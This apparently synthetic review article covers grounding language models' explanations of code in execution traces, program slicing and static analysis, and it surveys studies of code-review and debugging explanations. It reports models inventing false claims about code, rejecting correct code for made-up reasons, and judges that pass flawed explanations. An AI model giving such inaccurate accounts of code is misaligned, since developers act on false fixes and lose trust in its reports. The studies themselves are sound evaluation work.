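# Grounding language models' explanations of code in program analysis and execution traces

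## Invented explanations of code, and what analysis and execution can show

Programmers use large language models to explain code as well as to write it. A model can summarise a function, comment on a code change, explain to a student why a program fails or write up a security flaw. All of these texts contain statements about how code behaves, some of which are false. Grounding means tying a model's prompt or answer to facts that a deterministic program has computed about the code, such as the values a variable took in a real run. Most of these programs are ordinary developer tools, such as compilers, debuggers, test runners and analysers.

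A fabricated explanation is a statement about what code does, or why it fails, that the code or its execution does not support. Wrong code is a separate, better-studied problem. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" mainly for output that parses but does the wrong thing, fails to run or departs from the request. It adds that hallucinations are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes because both result in incorrect output. Tests can expose errors in generated code but not a false explanation, which can accompany working code or a real bug that the model has correctly reported but wrongly explained.

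*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear example of a false explanation of harmless code. A Java change replaces a call that waits for a user record with one that fetches the record in the background. The model's review comment describes the change as "vulnerable to SQL injection", an attack that inserts database commands through user input, and recommends prepared statements. The change contains no SQL, builds no query and leaves the database access as it was. A tired reviewer might still act on the advice because it would be sensible for many other changes. Another comment in the paper recommends `isPresent()`, a method of Java's `Optional` type, for a value that the new code treats as a plain string by taking its length, and a compiler would have rejected that suggestion.

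### How often review comments are wrong

The published rates depend heavily on what the annotators counted. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues split each comment into claims and counted the comment as unsupported unless the code change fully supported every claim. Their annotators applied this rule to 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written on changes from the software company Atlassian, and found 32 (22%) unsupported. The rule would also reject a correct remark about code outside the change, so an unsupported comment is not necessarily false.

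Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, found much higher rates, with hallucinations in 42.8–47.0% of review comments and 14.2–21.6% of commit messages, the short notes that describe a change. They used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, and their count includes comments that only summarise the change when they should criticise it. Comments that conflict with the code made up 23.9–26.5%. One of these asks to replace `orderPathKey`, which occurs nowhere in the change, with `orderPath`.

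The best figure for tools in current use comes from *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). Experts checked 150 comments from 11 deployed review tools against the full code change. They rated 34 comments (22.7%) factually wrong. Another 91 (60.7%) described an issue that was real when the tool commented, and the remaining 25 were partly accurate. Three studies using different rules have therefore all found figures near a quarter. The similarity may be chance, but the problem has clearly persisted beyond the small models of 2025.

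Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a March 2026 announcement, reports a far lower number for the company's own review tool. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The tool uses agents that try to verify each bug before they post it. (An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results before it answers.) The figure leaves out false findings that engineers ignore without marking, and the announcement doesn't compare the tool with a version that skips verification.

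### Right verdict, wrong reason

Security research offers clear examples of models reaching a correct verdict for a false reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a C function in which a call to `strncpy` reads past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who followed this report would fix the wrong line. Across ten models, 30.3% of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasoning.

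Newer models still invent explanations of code. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) audited four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, and found that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure includes claims that could not be checked from the code supplied, so it is not the rate of false claims. The test set also explains much of the result. On 64 vulnerable functions and their patched versions, the models were right 46–60% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%, and they give a reason even when a correct verdict is a lucky guess.

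Their example is a function that evicts an entry from a cache. According to a comment beside the call, `cache_remove` removes the entry, but it only deletes the entry from an index and frees no memory. The model relied on the stale comment and incorrectly reported that the next line reads freed memory. The program does read freed memory, but a few lines later, after a call to `free`.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed study of models' verdicts on ordinary code and the reasons they give. Jin and Chen used more than 700 short tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement, without letting them run it. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when asked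 for a repair as well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose much less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. A reason for rejecting correct code is false almost by definition. The models gave 4,190 reasons for such rejections. In 48.2% of these they alleged a flaw in the algorithm, often without giving an input that would expose it, and in 14.1% they cited a requirement that the task did not contain.

When a model correctly rejected buggy code, its explanation usually identified the symptom (91–100% of cases, depending on model and benchmark) but identified the category of cause much less often (38–75%). GPT-4o did the grading, and some of the gap comes from the labels. In the example that Jin and Chen print, a digit-counting loop runs `while n != 12` where it should run until `n` is 0. The model's explanation identifies that condition but is graded a mismatch, because it describes the bug as missing logic and the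 benchmark labels it a wrong value. However, the explanation also includes an invented claim, that the loop stops early on 11223305 too. Repeatedly dropping the last digit never turns that number into 12, so the loop would run forever, as a single run would show.

Stronger models are better at naming real defects when they review code. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware designs, 94% of 1,309 correct detections named the real defect, although some weaker models cited defects that did not exist. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models wrote and ran their own tests on 90 patches to the Django web framework. They rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews. Most of their 205 rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the hidden test checks, though language models classified the reasons for rejection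 and no person validated the results. The models still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches in every setting. That figure is uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not have called for the behavior that the test checks.

### One function, read and run

A small Python function is enough to show what software can establish about an explanation. The function should return the average of the positive numbers in a list.

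```
1  def average_positive(xs):
2      total = 0
3      count = 0
4      for x in xs:
5          if x > 0:
6              total += x
7          count += 1
8      return total / count
```

On `[4, -2, 6]`, the function should return 5 but returns 3.33. Suppose a model explains that "the negative number is added to the total". This is a good guess, because the input contains a negative number and the result is too low. The model is also right to imply that the function is wrong.

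An execution trace records, in order, the statements a program executes and the values of its variables during one run. Here is the trace of this run, condensed to one row per pass through the loop:

| Pass | `x` | `x > 0` | `total` after the pass | `count` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | true | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | -2 | false | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | true | 10 | 3 |

`total` stayed at 4 on the second pass and finished at 10. If line 6 had run for -2, `total` would have dropped to 2 on that pass and finished at 8. These values show that the explanation is false, regardless of how plausible it sounds. A programmer who believed it would add a guard against negative numbers, which line 5 already provides. The values have to come from the Python interpreter, because a model that writes out the trace unaided makes errors.

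The second row also hints at the real fault, because `count` increased while `total` did not change. Static analysis, which computes facts about a program from its text without running it, shows why through control dependence, the relation between a statement and the condition that decides whether it runs. Line 6 depends on the test in line 5, but line 7 depends only on the loop in line 4, so it runs for every element, whatever its sign. The function therefore divides the sum of the positive numbers by the length of the whole list.

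A program slice also shows this. A slice is the subset of a program's statements that can affect, or be affected by, a chosen point. The backward slice from the value of `count` in line 8 contains lines 3, 4 and 7. It doesn't include the test in line 5, so no number's sign can influence the divisor. Slicing is unnecessary for an eight-line function, but in a program of fifty thousand lines it can spare the reader, or the model, most of the text.

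### What a trace and an analysis leave out

A trace covers only one input. On `[4, 6]` the function correctly returns 5, and the trace of that run shows no sign of a fault. On an empty list the loop never runs, `count` stays at 0, and line 8 divides by zero, which the trace of `[4, -2, 6]` does not reveal.

Static analysis can cover all inputs at once. A simple analyser might keep a range of possible values for each number. It would find that `count` in line 8 is 0 or more and warn of a possible division by zero, even if nobody had thought of the empty list. An analysis is sound if it covers every possible execution. A programmer can then rely on a result such as "this error cannot occur", as long as the analysis's stated assumptions hold (here, perhaps, that `xs` is a list of integers).

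A sound analyser can raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that no execution can trigger. If the function began by returning 0 for an empty list, the crash would be impossible, but the simple analyser would still warn about it. It merges the path on which the loop body never runs with all the others, and its ranges do not link the length of `xs` to the number of times the loop runs. A more precise analyser would remove this false alarm, but no analyser that always finishes can be both sound and free of false alarms on every program. Many everyday tools give up soundness to produce fewer warnings. Others leave the task of separating real errors from false alarms to people or, as in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), to language models, which makes the result depend on the model's own judgement again.

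Neither a trace nor an analysis contains the programmer's intention. The value 3.33 is the correct average if negative numbers are to count as zero. Line 7 is a bug only because of the function's name and the expected answer of 5. The obvious repair, moving line 7 under the `if`, also depends on what was intended. The old function returned 0 on `[-2]`, while the repaired one divides by zero, and a person has to decide what it should return.

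The same gap is common in code review. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 470 discussions in which developers replied to an agent's comment and left it unresolved. The developer defended the code as a deliberate choice in 112 of them, and the agent's suggestion was incorrect in 67. In one case, an agent warned that a change had removed Java setup steps that had never existed. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) traced incorrect comments to unwritten project knowledge (32%) and to code or documents outside the change (28%). A tool can fetch the code outside the change, but unwritten knowledge has to come from tests, specifications or the people who hold it.

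### Where the facts can enter

At the earliest, a tool can run the program or the analyser before the model answers and put the result into the prompt. The model then doesn't have to guess, for example, the value of the variable `total` on the second pass through a loop, but its answer can still contradict the result.

An agent can also gather facts as it works, by running the code, setting a breakpoint or trying an empty list. Shen and colleagues' reviewers worked this way. What the agent learns depends on what it chooses to run. If the code crashes on an empty list, an agent that never tries one will not see the crash.

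After a model answers, a checker can compare its claims with the facts. When a model rejected code and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of buggy code that was accepted rose slightly in most settings. This method checks the verdict but not the explanation. To check the explanation, Hu and colleagues require their model to fill in a structured record of which operation frees or reads which pointer, and a parser checks much of that record against the source code.

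Many checkers are themselves language models or other trained networks, so they do not ground explanations in the sense used here. The best judge in *HalluJudge* reads the comment and the code change and reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.85, which is useful for filtering but still misses some invented claims. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) starts from the attractive idea that a valid criticism should stop applying once someone repairs the defect it names, but still apply after unrelated edits. However, a trained network does the scoring, and it distinguishes defective code from the repaired version 77% of the time. Adding more models does not solve the problem either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library before a single test refuted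 it.

The most drastic option is to use the model only to explain a result established without it. A sound analyser determines whether the division by zero can occur, or a reproducible crash is the test of whether the bug is real. The explanation can still be false. A crash on the empty list proves that `average_positive` has a bug, but the model could wrongly attribute it to the negative numbers.

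## Execution traces written into the prompt

The most direct way to use a trace is to record it before the model answers and paste it into the prompt. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, tested this on program repair, in which a model must fix a faulty program. For Python, they used PySnooper, a library that programmers enable by adding one line above a function. As the function runs, PySnooper logs every new variable, changed value, call, return and exception, along with the line of code where each occurred. Haque and colleagues removed the timestamps and terminal formatting from the log and put it in the prompt after the program and the failing test.

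One of their examples is a search function that should return 6 but returns `None`, which is all the failing test shows. A few lines of the trace make the bug clear with almost no explanation. The function sets `index` to 0, defines an inner function named `helper` and returns `None`. All of the search code is inside `helper`, which is never called.

Some traces had more than 10,000 entries, so Haque and colleagues limited every prompt to 200 lines. This shortened 5% of the trace prompts on one dataset and almost 10% on another. Since the trace came last in the prompt, truncation probably removed the record of the end of the run, where a wrong result appears.

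### What the trace added to a failing test

Haque and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on faulty programs from three collections: student submissions in Python (Refactory), submissions to online programming problems (RunBugRun) and Java programs with artificial bugs (HumanEval-Java). In a preliminary experiment, prompts with an error message always did better than prompts with the code alone, so they dropped the code-only prompt and published no figures for it. They compared a prompt containing the failing test with one that also contained the trace. In a third version, called Self-Debug, the prompt contained the failing test and asked the model to trace the run itself. The models wrote one fix for each failing test, and the table gives the share of fixes that passed all of the program's tests.

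| Model | Programs | Failing test | Failing test and real trace | Failing test and imagined trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Refactory | 52.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval-Java | 38.0% | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | RunBugRun | 46.5% | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4 | Refactory | 79.1% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval-Java | 49.3% | 51.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | RunBugRun | 52.9% | 55.8% | 60.2% |

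Adding the real trace helped in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4. The gains were small, with 11 more correct fixes out of 634 on HumanEval-Java and 16 more out of 559 on RunBugRun. They could be noise, because each prompt was answered only once. On Refactory, GPT-4 produced 31 fewer correct fixes out of 579 with the trace, which Haque and colleagues could not explain.

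On two of the three collections, HumanEval-Java and RunBugRun, the median trace behind a failed fix was longer and contained more variable changes than the median trace behind a successful one. On the third, Refactory, the traces behind failed fixes were shorter. A long trace may distract a model, but harder programs also tend to run longer, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

Haque and colleagues then had a version of GPT-4 condense each trace before it went into the repair prompt. This produced the highest share of correct fixes in three of the six rows, including 57.2% for GPT-4 on HumanEval-Java. However, a condensed trace is weaker grounding than the raw log, because a model can change a trace when rewriting it. When GPT-4 only had to copy each trace entry next to the matching line of code, it did so exactly right for 88% of working Refactory programs, 79% of failing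 ones and 45% of a more varied set. Ordinary software can shorten a trace without this risk, for example by keeping only the entries that belong to a program slice.

### Writing the values beside the code

Placing trace entries next to the code is an older idea. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, wrote the whole trace as comments at the ends of the program's own lines. Each comment lists only the variables that the line changed, with a number for the position in the run. A line that runs more than three times keeps its first two entries and its last. In this format, the failing run of `average_positive` looks like this:

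```
1  def average_positive(xs):   # (0) xs=[4, -2, 6];
2      total = 0               # (1) total=0;
3      count = 0               # (2) count=0;
4      for x in xs:            # (3) x=4; (6) x=-2; (8) x=6;
5          if x > 0:
6              total += x      # (4) total=4; (9) total=10;
7          count += 1          # (5) count=1; (7) count=2; (10) count=3;
8      return total / count    # (11) __return__=3.3333333333333335
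```

The format does not record the result of an `if` condition, so line 5 has no comment. A reader can infer the result from the numbered entries. Entry 6 sets `x` to -2 and entry 7 is on line 7, so line 6 did not run for that value.

The comments also save space. About 95% of the repair tasks that Ni and colleagues built fit into 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) with all three traces included, compared with 60% in an earlier format that repeats each executed line with its variables. Large data structures remain a problem because the comments print every element of a list. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model could instead choose which values to inspect in a debugger.

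This layout does not always help models. When Haque and colleagues moved their traces into inline comments, the share of correct fixes fell in all four Python results. They suspected this was because models see few such comments in training and because comments inside a loop put more text between parts of the program.

### When a trace helps a repair

Ni and colleagues found much larger benefits than Haque and colleagues did. On Ni and colleagues' main benchmark of faulty Python programs, GPT-4 fixed 63.2% with traces and 44.8% without them. But their prompt without traces listed the tests and left out what the program had returned, whereas Haque and colleagues' failing-test prompt included the wrong result. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the returned value or the exception rather than from the intermediate execution steps.

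Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, express this difference mathematically. Let L be the faulty line, b the verdict of the test (pass or fail), y the value that the program returned and τ the full trace. The mutual information I(L; o) measures, in bits, how much an observation o reduces the uncertainty about L. For a fixed program and test, the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict, so

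I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, but identifying the faulty line among 32 equally likely candidates takes five bits. An execution trace can contain information about the fault that the returned value lacks. A model may still be unable to use that information, and the relevant part can be hard to find in a long trace.

Adnan and Kuhn tested this with four Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They selected tasks that each model had failed six times and that ended in a wrong result rather than a crash. The models had received error messages for the last five attempts. Adnan and Kuhn restarted the repair process with an inline trace of the first failing test, capped at 6,000 characters. They clipped long values and kept only the first four and last two entries of long sequences. For comparison, the models also made six fresh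 attempts without feedback.

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the models repaired 299 of the 1,014 failures with one trace and 227 with fresh attempts. (The 299 repairs are 29.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%.) With traces of every failing test, they repaired 261. On competition problems from LiveCodeBench, fresh attempts repaired 29 of 449 failures and one trace repaired 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that competition programs more often use the wrong algorithm, in which case the trace shows the code running as written. They did not label the causes of the failures, so this remains a guess. The experiment also did not test restarting with ordinary error messages and no trace, which might have produced part of the gain on BigCodeBench.

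In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied both training and prompting and reported the broadest negative result. They fine-tuned three open models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of faulty and corrected programs, either without traces or with trace information in one of five formats, including NExT's comments. Without traces, the three models repaired 39.2%, 29.1% and 24.9% of the test programs. The best trace format added at most 1.3 percentage points.

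By Wang and colleagues' count, a model trained without traces came first in seven of nine comparisons on writing new code. The models counted as trained without traces include some with no repair training at all. In all nine comparisons, at least one of the five trace formats did better than the same training data without traces, although picking the best format after seeing the results favours the traces.

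They also gave traces to seven models while the models were answering, either as feedback on failed attempts or to help choose among several candidates. Their table lets us compare scores with and without traces for the same procedure in 56 cases. The trace raised the score in 21, lowered it in 21 and made no difference in 14, six of which involved models that already scored 100%. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test set of about 26 problems, where one problem changes the score by almost four points.

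These figures undermine the claim that trace text reliably helps a model produce working code. They do not refute NExT, which trained a different model, PaLM 2-L, in repeated rounds on its own successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured only code and predicted values, so their results do not show whether a trace makes an explanation more accurate.

*From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) describes a more successful system, TraceRepair, which used GPT-3.5 to correctly fix 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. Several competing systems fixed fewer with stronger models. TraceRepair combines traces with a debate between repair strategies, so it is unclear how much the traces contributed to the result.

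### Traces that the model imagines

In the last row of the table above, GPT-4 repaired more programs after imagining a trace than after reading the real one, though the traces it writes are often inaccurate. When Haque and colleagues separately asked GPT-4 to write out full traces, these exactly matched the real runs for 50% of 34 working Refactory programs, 26% of 38 failing ones and 15% of 300 programs from another collection. GPT-4 often added or missed variable changes inside loops. It sometimes silently patched the code to avoid an exception, so its trace described a program the student had not written. A model can still find a working fix after describing the run incorrectly, since the tests check only the fix.

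Small error rates compound quickly in a simulated run. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that a model with a 98% chance of getting each step right has a 36% chance of getting 50 steps right in a row.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini on 427 correct Python programs. Each program had 12 inputs: five ordinary, five at the limits of what the task allows and two invalid. The models had to work out the results without running the code. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input. The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers on valid inputs and sorted the failures into nine categories. The counts below are totals for all four models.

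| Category | Failures | Example or typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 (48%) | 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 comes out as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 (9%) | A loop over `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which is empty, runs 11 times |
| Misreported final output | 116 (8%) | The steps give "aaayyyaba", the answer is "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 (8%) | Updates inside a loop are missing |
| Missing verification | 99 (7%) | 2639 counts as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
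| Misread input | 97 (7%) | A string or its length is wrong |
| Control flow | 89 (6%) | A false condition counts as true |
| Python's built-in functions | 55 (4%) | The MD5 hash of a string is wrong |
| Hallucination | 34 (2%) | A slow program supposedly exceeds a time limit |

Only 2% of these failures are labeled "hallucination", a term Abdollahi and colleagues reserve for results with no connection to the execution. Under the broader definition of a fabricated explanation, nearly every row counts, because a student who reads that a loop runs 11 times when it never runs has been misinformed about the program, whether the model invented the result or made a slip.

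The study also leaves out false steps that still led to a correct answer. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) measured these by comparing intermediate values with the Python interpreter's. CodeReasoner-7B, a model trained only on whether its final answers were right, predicted 85.6% of the outputs correctly but only 63.5% of the intermediate values, which matter more to someone reading the explanation. Rewarding correct steps as well raised the figures to 91.6% and 80.7%.

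Some models train directly on recorded traces, and they fail in more specific ways. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied CWM, a model that predicts the next statement and the values of all variables at each step. CWM gave the correct output for 85.0% of the short programs in CruxEval and 91.4% of those in HumanEval. Some of the errors occurred because the run was too long for the model's token limit. Of the remaining errors on CruxEval, 73% involved strings, although strings made up 46% of the outputs.

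Rahmani attributes the string errors to the way models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is one token on its own, but that token does not occur when the model reads "a-.-.b", so the model fails to find the separator inside the string. He tested this explanation by nesting simple functions. With five nested functions, CWM made no errors on ten examples each of numbers, lists and five other kinds of data. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five.

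Over long runs, the main problem was instead that CWM invented the next statement, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the true statement at each step, the model still had the right values in 90% of cases after 128 steps. A recorded trace supplies the same information by showing which line ran next.

Even with better training, a model cannot always determine a program's next state from its code. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that real programs branch on random numbers, hidden settings and replies from outside services. In these cases, a model can at best estimate how likely each possible next state is.

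Simulating execution can still be useful when running the code is slow, costly, or impossible because dependencies are missing. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models on real traces retold in plain language. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CruxEval from 48.5% to 75.5%. They also trained CWM both to solve competition problems and to predict outputs. It then correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80–87% of the time, depending on the problem set. These predictions were accurate enough to help choose between candidate programs, and real execution was only slightly better. However, someone reading a single explanation based on such a prediction cannot tell whether the prediction is among the 13–20% that are wrong.

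### What models write about a real trace

Nearly all of these results concern repairs or predicted outputs, so they bear on explanations only indirectly. Abdollahi and colleagues tested something a little closer to explanation, using 439 of the computation errors. They located the faulty step by hand, calculated the right value with Python, and gave it to the model along with the correct part of its reasoning. This corrected 58% of the answers. In the other cases, some models ignored the value, some made a different mistake later, and some introduced new errors while revising. An automatic tool would probably correct fewer answers, because it would also have to find the faulty step.

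Ni and colleagues evaluated the explanations themselves. Before special training, PaLM 2-L explained the bugs correctly only about 30% of the time, and it mentioned exceptions that were not in the traces it was given. Training raised its overall rating from 34.9% to 50.5%. Human raters judged 35 of 104 bug explanations by GPT-3.5 incorrect and unhelpful, and another 26 only partly correct. The raters did not compare explanations written with and without a trace, so the ratings do not measure how many false claims the traces prevented.

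Ni and colleagues compared explanations written with and without a trace indirectly, by giving them to smaller models and counting how many programs those models could then repair. The smaller models repaired 44.8% of programs when given explanations that GPT-4 had written with a trace, and about 30% when given explanations written without one. Traces did not improve GPT-3.5's explanations by this measure. The repair rate measures how useful an explanation is, and a useful explanation can still contain false statements.

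A trace can also narrow the model's attention to the errors recorded in it. In one of Ni and colleagues' examples, a function crashes with a type error, but it would return the wrong position even if it didn't crash. The trained model explained the crash and missed the second bug, which does not show in the trace.

In another example, the trained model's explanation includes a false claim that the trace contradicts. The program should sort the words within each of several short lists, but it also reorders the lists themselves. The model identified this fault, and its fix passed the tests. However, it also wrote that the last list in one test was already sorted, although the trace in its prompt shows the program changing that list from `['f', 'e']` to `['e', 'f']`. NExT's training procedure would accept this explanation as a good example because it keeps any explanation whose fix passes the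 tests.

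## Which evidence improves an explanation of a failing test

Most experiments that include traces in prompts mainly score the repaired program rather than the explanation. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) gave three models different selections of evidence about the same failing tests, then scored and compared the explanations the models wrote.

### Twelve defects and eight kinds of evidence

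The defects come from Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs that TraceRepair also used. Porbeck and colleagues chose 12 that lie within a single function and that a unit test reproduces in one or two steps. Models may have seen these well-known bugs and their fixes in training, so the researchers translated each one into Python by hand and checked that its test still failed as expected. Without an explanation, the models fixed 72–78% of the Java originals but only 31–50% of the translations. Memorised fixes would explain this drop, but the researchers judged the Java fixes by reading them and the Python fixes by running the test.

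Each prompt contained one or more of eight modules. The table shows what each module would contain for `average_positive` if a test expected 5 for `[4, -2, 6]`.

| Module | Contents | For `average_positive` |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The source code | The whole function |
| Error | The message from the failing test | 3.33 does not equal 5 |
| Test | The failing test | The call and the expected 5 |
| Docstring | The function's documentation, if it has any | Empty |
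| Block slice | The innermost block around the starting line | The whole function |
| Backward slice | Executed lines that could have affected the starting line | Lines 2–8 |
| Forward slice | Lines in the same function that the starting line could affect | Line 8 |
| Union slice | The backward and forward slices together | Lines 2–8 |

A tracer runs the failing test and records which lines of the faulty file execute. Slicing starts from the first line in that file that raises an exception or, if there is none, from the last line that ran. `average_positive` returns a wrong value without crashing, so its slices start from line 8. The backward slice follows each variable to the executed lines that set it and adds the conditions and loops around those lines. Line 8 uses both `total` and `count`, so the slice includes the whole function body. A slice from `count` alone has only three lines,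 but starting there requires already suspecting `count`.

This procedure approximates dynamic slicing. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) distinguishes a static slice, which includes every statement that might matter on some input, from a dynamic slice, which includes only statements that ran on one particular input. If `average_positive` receives `[-2]`, line 6 never runs, and a dynamic slice from line 8 omits lines 5 and 6. A smaller slice is easier to read but can omit the fault. If the condition on line 5 were mistakenly `x > 10`, line 6 would never run on `[4, -2, 6]`, and the dynamic slice would omit the faulty condition.

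Programmers used dynamic slices to find faults long before language models existed. In *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021), slicing reached the fault earlier than the best statistical method for 243 of 369 bugs. The slices need to come from ordinary software rather than a language model, since most of the models in *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) computed them poorly.

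Porbeck and colleagues tested each of the eight modules alone, all 28 pairs, all 56 triples and one prompt with all eight, for a total of 93 combinations. They ran each combination three times per bug on each of gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, producing more than 10,000 explanations of only 12 bugs.

### Six yes-or-no criteria

An explanation earns one point for each criterion it meets. Simple formulas determine whether it meets two of the criteria, and a model judge (a language model that scores text against written criteria) assesses the other four.

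| Criterion | Requirement | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A Flesch–Kincaid school grade of 12 or lower, based on sentence and word length | Formula |
| Problem identification | Names the correct problem | Model |
| Causal chain | Connects the fault to the failure coherently | Model |
| Actionability | Gives concrete next steps | Model |
| Grounding | Contains at least two references to code, such as line numbers or function names | Formula |
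| Brevity | Is short enough | Model |

Porbeck and colleagues compared the model judges with 12 people, mostly computer science graduate students. The participants read a short description of each bug's true cause and rated 24 explanations, which the three models also judged. gpt-5-mini had written all 24 from the prompt that included all the evidence.

| Criterion | Ratings in which people passed the explanation | Average agreement between judges and people |
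|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Causal chain | 78.1% | 74.3% |
| Actionability | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 57.9% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that a model judge can reliably replace people on the first three criteria. However, a judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people more often than the average model judge does on all four criteria, in 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of ratings respectively.

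The published percentages also show that the judges rarely rejected the causal chain when people did. People rejected it in 63 of 288 ratings. In those cases, gpt-5-mini also rejected it 7 times, DeepSeek 4 times and Grok once. Judges rejecting at random, at the same overall rates, would have matched people about as often.

The study also can't show whether a model judge would recognise an explanation that most people consider wrong. People often disagreed with each other, but their consistency figures imply that a majority never rejected any of the 24 explanations on the first three criteria.

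There are other reasons to doubt models' judgments of code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that when models wrongly accepted code, 37% of the time it was because they missed its faulty behaviour. When they wrongly rejected code, the most common reason (33%) was that they made things up, for example by criticising statements that the code did not contain.

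### What raised the scores

Code and tests helped most. In prompts with two modules, DeepSeek's explanations scored 1.18 points higher if one module was the code and 0.97 higher if one was the test. The same two modules helped Grok, and the union slice raised its scores by 0.47 points in two-module prompts. gpt-5-mini benefited mainly from slices. When slices were provided on their own, explanations earned points mostly on the grounding criterion. The prompts printed slices with line numbers, which makes the lines easy to cite, so a higher score may not reflect a better understanding of the bug.

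The docstring lowered DeepSeek's scores by 0.44 to 0.61 points. Porbeck and colleagues suggest that it adds noise, but every pair contained exactly two modules, so including the docstring meant leaving out something else. Even a blank docstring would look harmful because it would replace the code or the test. A fairer comparison would add the docstring to a prompt that contains both the code and the test.

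The scores give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that overly large contexts tend to produce vague explanations. The prompt with all eight modules scored higher than any module alone for DeepSeek (4.53 points out of 6) and Grok (4.08). Triples also beat pairs for both models. Only gpt-5-mini did better with less, scoring 1.64 with the error message alone and 1.36 with all eight modules. The experiment also barely tests large contexts, because all the evidence about a bug in one function makes a fairly short prompt.

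gpt-5-mini's low scores are also hard to reconcile with the rating study. There, it passed 84–90% of its own explanations on each of the four judged criteria, which adds up to about 3.5 points. The rating study covered eight of the 12 defects. Even if the other four had scored zero, the average would be about 2.3, well above 1.36.

Repair studies have tested slices on larger programs. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) slices both the failing test and the program. In one example, a test deletes the word "three" from a text buffer, but a search for "three" still finds it at position 6. The failing line contains only the search. The slices add the deletion and the statement that reduces the buffer's recorded size. Together these reveal that the search mistakenly covers the buffer's full capacity instead of the part in use.

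With both the program slice and the sliced test, DeepSeek-V3 correctly fixed 313 bugs from Defects4J. It fixed 230 without the program slice, 282 with the full test in place of the sliced one, and 193 with only the failing line and error message. Wu and colleagues told the model which function was faulty. When a standard tool had to find the function, the number of correct fixes fell from 313 to 232.

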